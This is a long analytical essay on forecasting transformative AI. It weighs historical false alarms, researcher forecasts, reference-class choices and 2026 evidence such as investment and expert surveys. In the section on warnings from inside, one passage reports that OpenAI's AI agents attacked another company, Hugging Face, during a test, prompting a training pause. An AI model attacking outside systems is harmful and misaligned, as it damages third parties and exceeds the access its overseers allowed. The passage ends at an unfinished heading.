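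These underestimates do not show that transformative AI is near, because most of them concern how fast scores would rise, not how much progress is still needed. A program that improves from 7% to 50% on mathematics problems in about a year may soon reach 100%, but nobody knows how close a perfect score would bring it to doing most intellectual work.

A correct forecast of next year's scores also doesn't show much skill at predicting when transformative AI will arrive. Steinhardt did much better when he tried again in 2022. The MATH score a year later was at the 41st percentile of his prediction and the MMLU score at the 66th, so both were close to what he expected. He had recent results to learn from and could check his forecast after a year. No one has had that kind of practice with transformative AI, because it hasn't arrived.

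In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on how well people predict events ten or more years ahead and found very little he could use. The best-known studies of forecasting skill mostly cover much shorter periods, often one to six months. Many older long-range forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer would count. In Prieto's data, accuracy didn't fall between questions due within a year and those about two years away, which is encouraging but only limited evidence about forecasts twenty years ahead.

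Longer-range forecasts about AI also look unstable. In Grace's 2016 survey, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When the question was about automating every occupation, which should have meant much the same thing, the median was 2138. On Metaculus, forecasters cut about twenty years from their date for general AI after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, added about fifteen back for no obvious reason, and then cut it even further in 2022.

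Alexander suspects that many people choose a wait that sounds reasonable and keep giving the same one each time they are asked. The two surveys were six years apart, and the typical milestone date moved three years later between them, about half the shift expected if the researchers had kept giving the same wait. If Alexander is right, their good results in 2016 may have been partly luck.

The best case for trusting people who expect transformative AI soon rests on more than their success with benchmarks. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls meeting people at a 2015 conference who thought AI might soon become enormously important. Some of them built careers on that belief before OpenAI existed. Matthews dismissed them in print and now thinks he was clearly wrong. He adds that two forecasters from the same community, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford,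 were very accurate about AI in 2025, and that their main mistake was underestimating how much AI companies would earn.

This is a success, and it is harder to explain as luck than a single benchmark forecast. But someone who believed in 2015 that AI could soon matter enormously might have expected transformative AI in 2030, 2060 or later, so being right about AI's importance does not establish when transformative AI will arrive. Matthews also chose this group after seeing that it had done well. A fair test of such communities would have to include the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists he mentions, whose speculations went badly wrong.

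## Counting the false alarms

The false-alarm rate for this history depends heavily on what we count as an alarm and how we divide up the years, and sensible people can disagree about both.

### Five decades

Suppose the sign is that several leading AI researchers publicly expect human-level machine intelligence within twenty years. Nobody can call such a forecast false until the twenty years are up, so a count made in October 2026 has to stop at forecasts from about 2005. A count starting in 1956, when the field got its name, covers five decades.

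The sign clearly appeared in two of the five decades, 1956–65 and 1966–75. Simon and Good made their boldest predictions in the first, and in 1972 more than a quarter of the computer scientists in Michie's survey still expected adult-level machines within twenty years. Such forecasts then became rare. The rule of succession adds one to the number of alarms and two to the number of decades, which gives a false-alarm rate of 3/7. Seeing the sign can therefore multiply the odds that human-level machines are near by at most 7/3, or about 2.3.

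Including the excitement about expert systems would add 1976–85 and 1986–95, because that boom lasted for most of the 1980s. Four alarms in five decades give a rate of 5/7 and a limit of 1.4. But most buyers of expert systems seem to have wanted useful tools, so this count better fits a vaguer sign, such as a surge of money and attention in AI.

A sign can also be so specific that it appeared in no earlier decade. Before 2006, for instance, no single program could write working software, translate between dozens of languages and pass a law exam. With no false alarms in five decades, the rate is 1/7 and the limit is 7.

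| Sign | Decades with the sign | False-alarm rate | Highest likelihood ratio | A 10% prior rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers expect human-level machines within twenty years | 2 of 5 | 3/7 | 2.3 | 21% |
| Either that or an AI boom of any kind | 4 of 5 | 5/7 | 1.4 | 13% |
| Something no earlier decade had | 0 of 5 | 1/7 | 7 | 44% |

Two people who both began at 10% could therefore end up at 13% and 44% without disagreeing about anything that happened.

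The limit of 7 is the easiest to abuse, because every boom has something new about it. The Logic Theorist was new in 1956, SHRDLU around 1970, XCON in 1980 and Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion in 1997. If the sign is that a machine has just done something no machine could do before, it appeared in at least four of the five decades, so its limit falls back to 1.4 or less.

The limit depends slightly on where the decades begin. The first wave covered parts of the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, so counting by calendar decades gives three alarms instead of two and lowers the limit from 2.3 to 1.75. Starting in 1946 adds a decade without an alarm and raises the limit to about 2.7. There is a good case for this earlier start, because a count that begins with the first alarm will always include at least one.

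The length of the forecast matters more. Ten-year forecasts made as late as 2015 have expired, so there are six decades to count, but far fewer forecasts qualify. The best candidate is John McCarthy's. Muehlhauser quotes Hans Moravec as saying that McCarthy hoped for a fully intelligent machine within ten years when he started an AI project at Stanford in 1963, and that this seemed plausible then. If that is the only case, the false-alarm rate is 2/8 and the limit is 4. A forecast of "within ten years" from leading researchers may therefore be stronger evidence than one of "within twenty", because their predecessors made it less often. But machine intelligence within ten years also has a lower prior probability.

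### Decades that were not separate trials

The rule of succession treats each decade as an independent trial, but these decades were not independent. The forecasts of 1956–65 and 1966–75 came from the same few laboratories, and some from the same men.

The quiet that followed was not independent either. Daniel Crevier, in a history of AI that Muehlhauser quotes, thought researchers had learned caution from their failed forecasts, and that some older researchers warned younger colleagues against overclaiming when the field revived in the 1980s. The quiet decades may therefore show how researchers behave after a public embarrassment, but they are weaker evidence of how researchers behave once most of the people who remember it have retired.

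Using longer periods roughly allows for this. If a mood lasts about a generation, the fifty years contain only two trials, 1956–80 and 1981–2005. Forecasts by leading researchers appear in one of them, which gives a limit of 2. Booms of any kind appear in both, which gives a limit of 1.3, and a sign with no precedent has a limit of 4. The two common signs hardly change, but the unprecedented one loses almost half of its possible strength.

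The false-alarm rate is the share of periods without imminent AI in which the sign appeared. Calculating it requires also counting the periods in which the sign did not appear. In everyday arguments, people usually count only the waves, and reason that because the first two came to nothing, the third probably will too. Their count would be the same whether the two waves came in fifty years or five hundred, although a wave would be much better evidence if there had been only two in five hundred years.

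The list does show that no wave has succeeded, but that would be just as true the day before one did.

### Counting forecasts

Another approach is to count individual forecasts, which far outnumber booms. Two researchers for the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

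They tested two jokes about the field. The first is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. This turned out to be wrong, since only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second is that AI is always about twenty years away, which is soon enough to make a researcher's work important but too late to embarrass him during his career. This one had more support, since by their count 34 of the 95 forecasts, or 36%, put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead.

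Researchers do tend to forecast machine intelligence in about twenty years, but the tendency is far too weak to make every such forecast worthless. A twenty-year forecast today would be no evidence (a likelihood ratio of 1) if researchers made it whatever the state of the field. But nearly two-thirds of the forecasts were not close to twenty years, and forecasts often differed by fifty years.

Fifteen of the forecasts had already failed by 2012, most of them from before the AI winter of the late 1980s. Their predicted dates had been about as far ahead as those of the other forecasts, and Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer forecasts contained the same errors. Their suspicion is reasonable, but people can arrive at "twenty years" by good reasoning as well as bad. The other 80 forecasts had not failed, because their dates hadn't come yet.

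The paper's most damaging finding, that experts and non-experts gave almost identical forecasts, was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) points out that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each forecaster arrived at a date, which included the entry "expert authority". That entry covered experts who relied on their own intuition, but also laypeople who relied on experts. Experts who used a model or an argument were counted as non-experts.

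Five people, including Good, Moravec and Kurzweil, were in both groups. Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist whose quotation from Minsky was probably invented, was on the expert side, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and Armstrong did a new count with four groups. Here "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on artificial general intelligence:

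| Group | Forecast 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecast more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

So the groups differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". The differences don't show which group knows best. People who believe general intelligence is close have more reason to work on it, so AGI researchers may have been optimistic before they became experts.

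Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, also cleaned up the collection. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates, survey averages and forecasts that the same person had repeated within ten years, among other entries, and added a few that were missing, which left 65 forecasts. It also replaced Armstrong's midpoints, which could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart.

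Six of the remaining forecasts date from before 1980, and all six predicted a wait shorter than the overall median of thirty years. If each had an even chance of doing so, this would happen only one time in 64, so the pioneers probably were unusually optimistic. Otherwise, forecasts from before and after 2000 predicted waits of about the same length. This similarity is less meaningful than it seems, because most of the forecasts come from the same twenty years.

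People who volunteered a forecast in public expected human-level AI roughly ten years earlier than similar people who answered surveys. AI Impacts had expected something like this, since people with surprising views are keener to advertise them. The estimate is rough, and about half the surveys showed no difference. But the result suggests that a historian who relies on published statements will overestimate how excited a field was.

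The 65 forecasts also do not represent 65 separate judgements. Muehlhauser sorted them into 5 by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, 23 from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, and 29 others. Those numbers add up to 75, so the 29 should almost certainly be 19. Muehlhauser also writes that the three named groups supply about 70% of the collection, and their 46 forecasts are 71% of 65.

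The people who searched for forecasts may also have tended to find those from their own circles. MIRI paid for the search, one of the 1990s futurists had co-founded MIRI, and MIRI had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser thinks searchers with friends in mainstream machine learning might have found a fairly different set.

The collection is therefore a poor source for a false-alarm rate. It has only six forecasts from the years of the clearest false alarm and many more from recent decades, most of which predict dates that haven't arrived yet. Like a list of waves, it also leaves out everyone who thought human-level AI was too far away to be worth a prediction.

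### The reference-class problem

All these counts face an old problem in the philosophy of probability. Any case belongs to many classes with different rates, and the rates don't show which class to use. A new restaurant belongs to the class of all new restaurants, but also to the class of restaurants on a street where the last three closed, and to the class of businesses started by an owner who has never failed. A banker deciding whether to lend to the restaurant's owner could defend almost any answer by choosing a class that supports it.

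The economist Robin Hanson prefers a much wider class than AI forecasts. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he lists earlier bursts of excitement and worry about automation in the 1820s, the 1910s, the 1930s, the 1960s, and the 1980s and 1990s. As a graduate student in Chicago, he believed the "gushy" articles about AI, and in 1984 he moved to Silicon Valley to join in. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that the main evidence people pointed to in each AI boom was impressive demonstrations.

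Hanson doesn't work out a false-alarm rate, but one can be calculated from his list. The bursts fall in six of the eighteen decades from the 1820s to the 1990s, which gives a rate of 7/20 and a limit of about 2.9, slightly higher than the limit of 2.3 from AI forecasts alone. Going back two centuries adds more alarms but even more quiet decades, so a burst looks rarer and counts for more. However, Hanson gave the list from memory and may have left out scares that would lower the limit.

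He concludes instead that if people have sounded the same alarm five times and been wrong each time, the chance that they are right now is "no more than one in five", which he adds could still be high enough to deserve attention. But that chance is a posterior probability, which can't be calculated from a list of failures without a prior. With a likelihood ratio of at most 2.9, a prior of 10% could rise to at most 24%, and a prior of 1% to about 3%.

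He also says the bursts come roughly every thirty years, although the gaps in his list range from about twenty years to ninety. On the podcast, he thought the boom of the 2010s was already past its peak. It has since grown enormously, so the cycle has been little help with the one boom he could have used it to predict.

An even wider class includes everyone who has thought their own time was decisive. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, assumes that humanity will last about 300,000 years, so a hundred-year life covers about 0.03% of that. (He mistakenly writes 0.33%.) He asks how likely it is that such a short span includes the most important period in history. He also thinks people naturally exaggerate the importance of their own time, so he wants extraordinary evidence before believing that AI will soon change everything.

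Alexander's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* replies that counting years makes sense for asteroid strikes, which are equally likely in any century. For events that depend on population, such as the birth of the greatest playwright, the chance of one falling in our time is about 7%, because about 7% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. Inventions depend on technical and economic progress, much of which is recent. Alexander guesses that the biggest advance in history so far had about a 15% chance of falling within deBoer's lifetime. He doubles this to get about a 30% chance of another such advance in a lifetime, because there have been two changes that large, the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

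The estimates of 0.03% and 30% differ by a factor of a thousand almost entirely because the two writers chose different classes. The 30% is shaky, since it comes from only two events and treats a share of past growth as the chance of a future revolution. But Alexander is right that technological revolutions aren't spread randomly across prehistory. In the rejoinder *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, deBoer objects that by this reasoning people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had just as much reason to think their times were extraordinary. Perhaps they did, but people in the 1810s who thought machines were changing the world were right.

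Both figures are priors, not false-alarm rates. To get a false-alarm rate from deBoer's class, someone would have to count both the generations that thought their own time was decisive and those that did not. Nobody seems to have done this.

People often defend their choice of reference class by calling it "the outside view". The phrase originally meant ignoring the details of a case and using the record of similar cases. Hanson mentions a well-known curriculum-design project in which the record of earlier projects was a better guide than the planners' own expectations. The method works well when the new case really is of the same kind as the earlier ones. But people now also use the phrase for extending a trend, trusting the experts, correcting for a suspected bias, or just feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. Some of these may be sensible, but the original method's good record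 is not evidence that they work. Even a comparison with the AI booms of the 1960s and 1980s is closer to an analogy than to a sample, because there are only two booms and they differ so much.

### Warnings that were not mistakes

Some failed warnings shouldn't count against the people who gave them. Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* describes a patient who insists on taking an experimental drug. His doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, but he takes it and is fine. She says the same about 250 mg and then 500 mg, and he is fine both times. He decides she is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Her earlier warnings were not mistakes, because she had only said each dose might be dangerous.

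Alexander thinks AI is like this, because it keeps advancing and must become powerful at some point. He contrasts it with warnings before every election that one party will abolish democracy if it wins. That danger need not grow from one election to the next, so repeated false alarms should make people return to what they believed before the warnings.

A failed warning should reduce trust more if it was made confidently. Suppose a forecaster had given human-level machines a 10% chance of arriving in each of the five decades after 1956. The chance of none arriving in all that time would have been 59%, so the failures would hardly count against her. If she had said 90% each time, the chance would have been one in 100,000. Simon expressed very little doubt when he wrote that machines "will be capable" of any human work within twenty years, so his failure should count heavily. Minsky's remark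 that machines "may" surpass us within a lifetime should count for much less.

But the doctor's warnings were also useless for telling a safe dose from a deadly one. She would have given the same warning at 1,000 mg whether or not that dose was fatal, so the warning had a likelihood ratio of 1. The patient should have been afraid because drugs are more dangerous at higher doses, which he could have known without her.

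Alexander is right that past false alarms are no reason to think transformative AI will never come, or to lower a prior that rises as the technology improves. But if people raise the alarm in most decades, another alarm is no reason to raise that prior by much either. The two points are compatible, though people tend to use only the one that suits them. Neither shows how steeply the prior should rise, just as a patient can know that some dose of a drug is deadly without knowing whether it is 1,000 mg or a million.

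### Which counts are defensible

The choice of class should depend on the sign being weighed, which makes it less arbitrary than it looks. If the sign is that leading researchers say human-level machines are twenty years away, the relevant question is how often leading researchers said this when it was false. The decade count measures this, and its limit is around 2 to 3 under most reasonable ways of dividing up the years. If the sign is the money going into AI, the right count is the one that includes expert systems, and its limit is about 1.4. Hanson's list suits a general fear that machines will take people's jobs.

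These classes include the quiet periods, and a person living at the time could have noticed the sign without knowing how things would turn out. Neither is true of a list of famous failures. Anybody can find a scare that came to nothing, such as MacAskill's example of the bicycle, and an opponent can answer with tobacco or leaded petrol, where people worried too little.

DeBoer's class, people who think their own time is decisive, is too vague to count. Its members may be thinking of a war or a religious revival, so their mistakes are weak evidence about when engineers will build a particular machine. Those mistakes are more relevant to the claim that we live at the hinge of history.

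The narrow class with no past alarms is defensible if somebody named the sign in advance, or if there is a good explanation of why the sign would be rare when human-level machines were far away. Even then, five decades without an alarm give it a limit of only 7, or 4 if moods last a generation. Any evidence stronger than that has to come from the explanation.

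## Signs that today's boom shares with earlier ones

Much of the evidence that people now give for imminent transformative AI resembles evidence from the 1960s or the 1980s. Eminent researchers expect it, investors are spending heavily, and businesses and governments are hurrying to adopt the technology. In the historical count, such signs have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.4 to 2.3. Today's signs differ from the earlier ones in some details, which might make them stronger evidence.

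### What the experts now expect

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI powerful enough to transform the world could be two years away, Semafor reported. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.

Later that month, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others published a paper about the "intelligence explosion" that might follow. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, summarises their reasoning in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, but companies can run many copies of an AI system at once, so automating the work could add the equivalent of millions more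 researchers, who would then build better systems. I. J. Good made much the same argument in 1959. Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that Hinton and the others call an explosion far from certain, and that hard-to-automate tasks and shortages of computing power are among the things they say could prevent it.

Some of today's forecasts also repeat earlier timescales. Fortune (2026) quotes Hinton as saying that AI will close the gap with Einstein, perhaps not in the next few years but over "the next 20 years". Simon and Good also said twenty years, so a forecast like this justifies little more than doubling the odds we give it, however eminent the forecaster.

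Amodei's two-year timeline is more unusual. There is no well-attested forecast that short from a leading researcher in the earlier waves, since Minsky denied making the one attributed to him in *Life*. Counting by decades, a sign with no precedent could have a likelihood ratio of up to 7. But Amodei wrote only that such AI "could" be two years away, and people can make that kind of claim in almost any decade.

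Amodei's forecast will be easy to check. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of predictions and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. If the same correction worked for longer forecasts, his two years would mean between 2028 and 2032. Nobody knows whether it does, because leaders who are good at predicting what their own engineers will finish this year may be no better than Simon at estimating how much work remains.

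Simon's chess prediction came true thirty years late, so he was right about the direction of progress but wrong about its speed. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams similarly separates views about the direction of AI from views about its speed and scale. Informed enthusiasts have been much better at predicting direction than speed, but the present question is mostly about speed.

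The number of famous names on the September paper is also weaker evidence than it seems. GovAI's summary relies heavily on what Anthropic and OpenAI report about automating their own research. Twenty eminent people convinced by the same two companies' reports provide less evidence than twenty who reached the same view from independent sources.

### What a wider panel expects

A broader group of experts is less excited. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before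 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

Multiplying these answers together gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 33% within twenty years and 40% by 2050. In Michie's 1972 survey, 27% of computer scientists expected adult-level machines within twenty years. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Michie's is a share of people rather than a probability, and the institute's definition is more demanding than his. Still, the typical expert today doesn't seem far more confident than a field that turned out to be wrong.

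The same experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture, well above the chance they gave to AGI by then. A few very high answers may have raised the average, but many of the experts may also think AI can transform the world before it outperforms professionals at everything.

The panel may be too cautious. It answered just before the summer when Amodei says progress sped up, and it has underestimated the pace of progress before. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow. If the proof is correct, the experts were much too cautious about mathematics, though the same may not be true of the rest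 of the economy.

Testimony from people who have changed their minds should count for more than that of lifelong enthusiasts. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and turn out safe, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Tabarrok's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), thinks the singularity has begun. He is sure he would have agreed with that in 2006 if someone had shown him the news of late 2026.

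Aaronson's test is weaker than it sounds, because many researchers in 1957 would have said the same of a computer world chess champion, and they would have been wrong. Looking at what people thought in the past helps keep them from changing the standard once a machine meets it, but they also knew less then about which standards mattered.

More testimony may not bring technologists and economists together. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that they remain far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground, and suggests that their starting beliefs may be the cause. By Bayes' theorem, if an economist starts at a probability of 1% and an engineer at 30%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 leaves them at about 2% and 46%.

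### Warnings from inside

Experienced researchers at the 1984 panel warned that expectations were too high, whereas in 2026 many of the people closest to the technology warn that progress is too fast. If today's boom were another expert-systems boom, more of them should be saying, as Schank did, that their problems look harder than they did ten years ago.

The present differs from the 1980s in this way, but not from the first wave. Insiders were right about the 1980s, but in the first wave Simon, Newell and Minsky were far too optimistic even though they knew their programs better than anyone, and some of the best criticism came from a philosopher.

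Leading AI figures also don't all agree now. An essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking lists Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever and Demis Hassabis among those who have given up on reaching superintelligence by making language models bigger. But Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's call to slow down, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His position is weak support for the view that AI has stalled, because a person can believe that bigger language models are not enough and still think dangerous machines are close.

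Warnings from company heads are also advertisements, because saying that a product may be too powerful to control suggests that it works. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a "positioning statement", and Alberto reports that some people took the September essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Amodei mentions accusations of hype and of wanting regulation that suits his company.

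A company head with something to sell might give a warning whether or not he believed it, so a commercial motive raises the false-alarm rate, though it doesn't make a warning false. Actions against the company's commercial interest are harder to explain this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead over competitors for the sake of its mission. But he is praising his own company, and outsiders can't easily tell what it would otherwise have earned.

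His offer to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, with access like an employee's, is better evidence, because a company that was exaggerating what its systems could do would risk being found out. OpenAI has promised evaluators the same access.

OpenAI also announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after a group of its AI agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test. The pause shows that OpenAI had a serious safety problem and was willing to lose time in a race with competitors because of it. It doesn't show that machine intelligence is near, since an AI system could cause a great deal of trouble on other people's computers and still be decades from doing most intellectual work.

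The companies have not acted as if they wanted to stop developing AI. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and wants limits on the speed of development instead. Acts that involved a real sacrifice are decent evidence that the warnings are sincere, but Simon was also sincere, and his forecasts were wrong.

### A boom a hundred times as large

Total investment in AI in 1985 was around $1 billion, or about 0.02% of the American economy. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 on data centres and other long-lasting assets. That is about 2.3% of an economy of roughly $32 trillion, a share about a hundred times larger than in 1985. The comparison is rough because the recent figure includes Amazon's warehouses and buildings abroad but leaves out every other company.

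Spending is still rising quickly. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027.

Google, Meta and Amazon can no longer pay for all their investment from their profits. Together they had about $36 billion left over after investment in the third quarter of 2025, but fell about $45 billion short a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the *Financial Times*. Shareholders have reacted, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost nearly $500 billion of its market value in one day in October, as Love and Soper (2026) report in *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*.

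The size of the boom is a doubtful basis for a likelihood ratio of up to 7, even though no earlier decade of AI research had spending on this scale. Nobody said in advance that spending above 1% of the economy would mean that transformative AI was near, and other technologies have had larger booms. At the height of Britain's railway mania in 1847, railway building took about 7% of national income by the usual estimates, three times the share that the four companies are spending now.

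Many of the railway investors lost their money, but the railways still changed the world. Similarly, American technology shares lost more than three-quarters of their value between 2000 and 2002, but the internet went on spreading. EconoFact describes this as a common pattern, in which a new technology eventually earns large returns, but later than investors expect, so investment and share prices collapse first.

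A bubble is different from a false alarm, because investors can lose a fortune on a technology that transforms the world if they pay too much or choose the wrong companies. If AI spending collapsed next year, it would show that investors had expected profits too soon, but not that transformative AI was far away. EconoFact gives the example of canals, which railways made redundant, and suggests that the same could happen to today's language models. In that case, people who expect transformative AI soon could be right about the date even if it came from a different technology than they expected.

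Railways and the internet suggest that people rarely put several percent of an economy into something useless, so the scale of investment in AI is good evidence that AI is not an empty fad. It is much weaker evidence that AI will do more than electricity or the internet did, because those also attracted enormous investment.

Suppose someone gives a 10% probability to transformative AI being near, 60% to AI being a major but ordinary technology, and 30% to its being a fad. These numbers are invented, as are the following ones. She thinks the chance of spending on this scale was 80% if transformative AI is near, 60% if AI is an ordinary technology, and 5% if it is a fad. After seeing the spending, she should give about 18% to transformative AI, 79% to an ordinary technology and 3% to a fad. The spending nearly rules out a fad, but most of the probability the fad loses goes to the ordinary technology.

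Investors may fund AI because they expect a good return, even if they don't believe it will be transformative. If people widely believed that AI would soon make the economy grow by 20% a year, they would try to borrow against their future wealth, and real interest rates should rise sharply. The economist Noah Smith discussed on a podcast why this had not happened. Financial markets are not especially good at predicting unprecedented events, but people who cite the investment boom as evidence should also count the absence of this rise in interest rates.

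### Customers and governments

Customer spending on AI is better evidence than investment in it, because customers can see what they are getting. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue from renting out computing power grew by 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 39% at Amazon, and more than doubled at Google. Azure alone took in $33.2 billion that quarter.

Some of that money comes from AI companies spending investors' funds, so the total overstates how much satisfied users are paying. Google has also admitted that its AI answers and chatbot do not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search results. Even so, nothing suggests that the AI market of the 1980s was remotely this large.

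People have also taken up AI quickly. In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that AI has so far spread faster than the personal computer in nearly every way. The computer took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. But a new user of AI usually needs only a web browser, whereas an office in 1985 had to buy the machines and teach people to type, so AI would probably have spread faster even if it were no more important than the computer.

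Alexander doesn't expect even very capable machines to be adopted immediately. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. Once it can, he gives only a 50% chance that it will be doing half of those jobs within ten years. Fast adoption is poor evidence that such machines are near, and if he is right, slow adoption would be poor evidence against it.

News about jobs can also mislead. Microsoft offered voluntary departure to about 60,000 employees in 2026 to control its budget, according to Finance.ua, but the offer could look like machines replacing people. A company that needs tens of billions of dollars for data centres has a reason to cut staff whether or not AI can do their work.

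Governments were enthusiastic about AI in the 1980s because they feared Japan. The rival is now China, but the argument has hardly changed. When President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, he said that "whoever wins AI wins", and Feigenbaum could have said the same about Japan's Fifth Generation project. Talk of a race shows that politicians think AI matters for national power. They thought so in the 1980s too, when the most impressive systems were lists of rules.

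The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, something nobody needed for the expert systems of 1984. The agreement suggests that officials take AI's present dangers seriously, but they could reasonably want a hotline even if human-level machines were fifty years away.

### Hanson's comparison

Robin Hanson sees the current boom as another burst of excitement about automation, based mainly on impressive demonstrations. His view is a useful corrective for anyone who has just seen one.

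Hanson called the peak too early, and the present boom has much more than demonstrations behind it, including customers who pay tens of billions of dollars a quarter for computing power. He could answer that XCON also had a satisfied customer, and that the present boom is larger than earlier ones but of the same kind.

A better reply is that if transformative AI really were near, the years before it would probably also contain impressive demonstrations, excited experts, too much investment and politicians afraid of falling behind. We should expect the resemblance to earlier booms whether Hanson is right or wrong, so it can't be much evidence for or against his view.

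## Signs that earlier booms lacked

Telling whether this boom is different requires evidence that earlier booms did not produce, and people most often cite four candidates. One system can now do many kinds of work, machines pass hard tests soon after people write them, the length of the tasks that machines can finish has grown at a rate that researchers have measured, and AI has begun to do some of the work of AI research.

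The historical record alone supports a likelihood ratio of at most about 7, even for a sign that no earlier boom showed. Going beyond the record requires judging how likely each sign would be if transformative AI were near, and how likely if it were still more than twenty years away. Any figures for these probabilities are rough judgements, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

### One system for many kinds of work

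The programs behind earlier booms each did one job. Deep Blue could not play checkers, and XCON had no rules for anything outside DEC's catalogue. By contrast, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, beat all other models on two tests of office work, a test of reasoning about pictures and a set of games it had never played. It also came first on tests of business workflows, where it completed only 43.5% of the tasks, and computer automation, where it completed 26.2%.

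The nearest precedent is the General Problem Solver, which Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in the late 1950s. Its problem-solving method was separate from the facts about any particular problem, so in principle it could work on anything. It solved logic exercises and several kinds of puzzle, but somebody first had to describe each problem in symbols, including every object, every allowed move and the goal, and that was often the hard part. The expert-system shells of the 1980s had the same limitation, since each new subject needed new rules. People can give a language model a new task by describing it in ordinary English.

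The breadth of today's models is a real difference from earlier booms, but it now looks like weaker evidence of near-human ability than many researchers would have thought before about 2020. Companies achieved this breadth by training models on text about nearly every subject, and the first models that could attempt almost anything were bad at most of it. Breadth may therefore come long before competence. Perhaps there is a 90% chance that a system this broad would exist by now if transformative AI is less than twenty years away, and a 40% chance if it is further off, which gives a likelihood ratio of a little over 2.

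The strongest objection is that breadth means less in a machine than in a person. Someone who can discuss law, medicine and chemistry can probably learn a fourth subject quickly, because people have to learn each one with the same limited mind. If a model was trained on all four, its knowledge of them doesn't show that it could learn a fifth. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) admits that the company was puzzled when its GPT-5.6 Sol model, which had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, did so badly at simple unfamiliar games. OpenAI blamed the way the test was run, and was at least partly right.

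### Hard tests that fall within months

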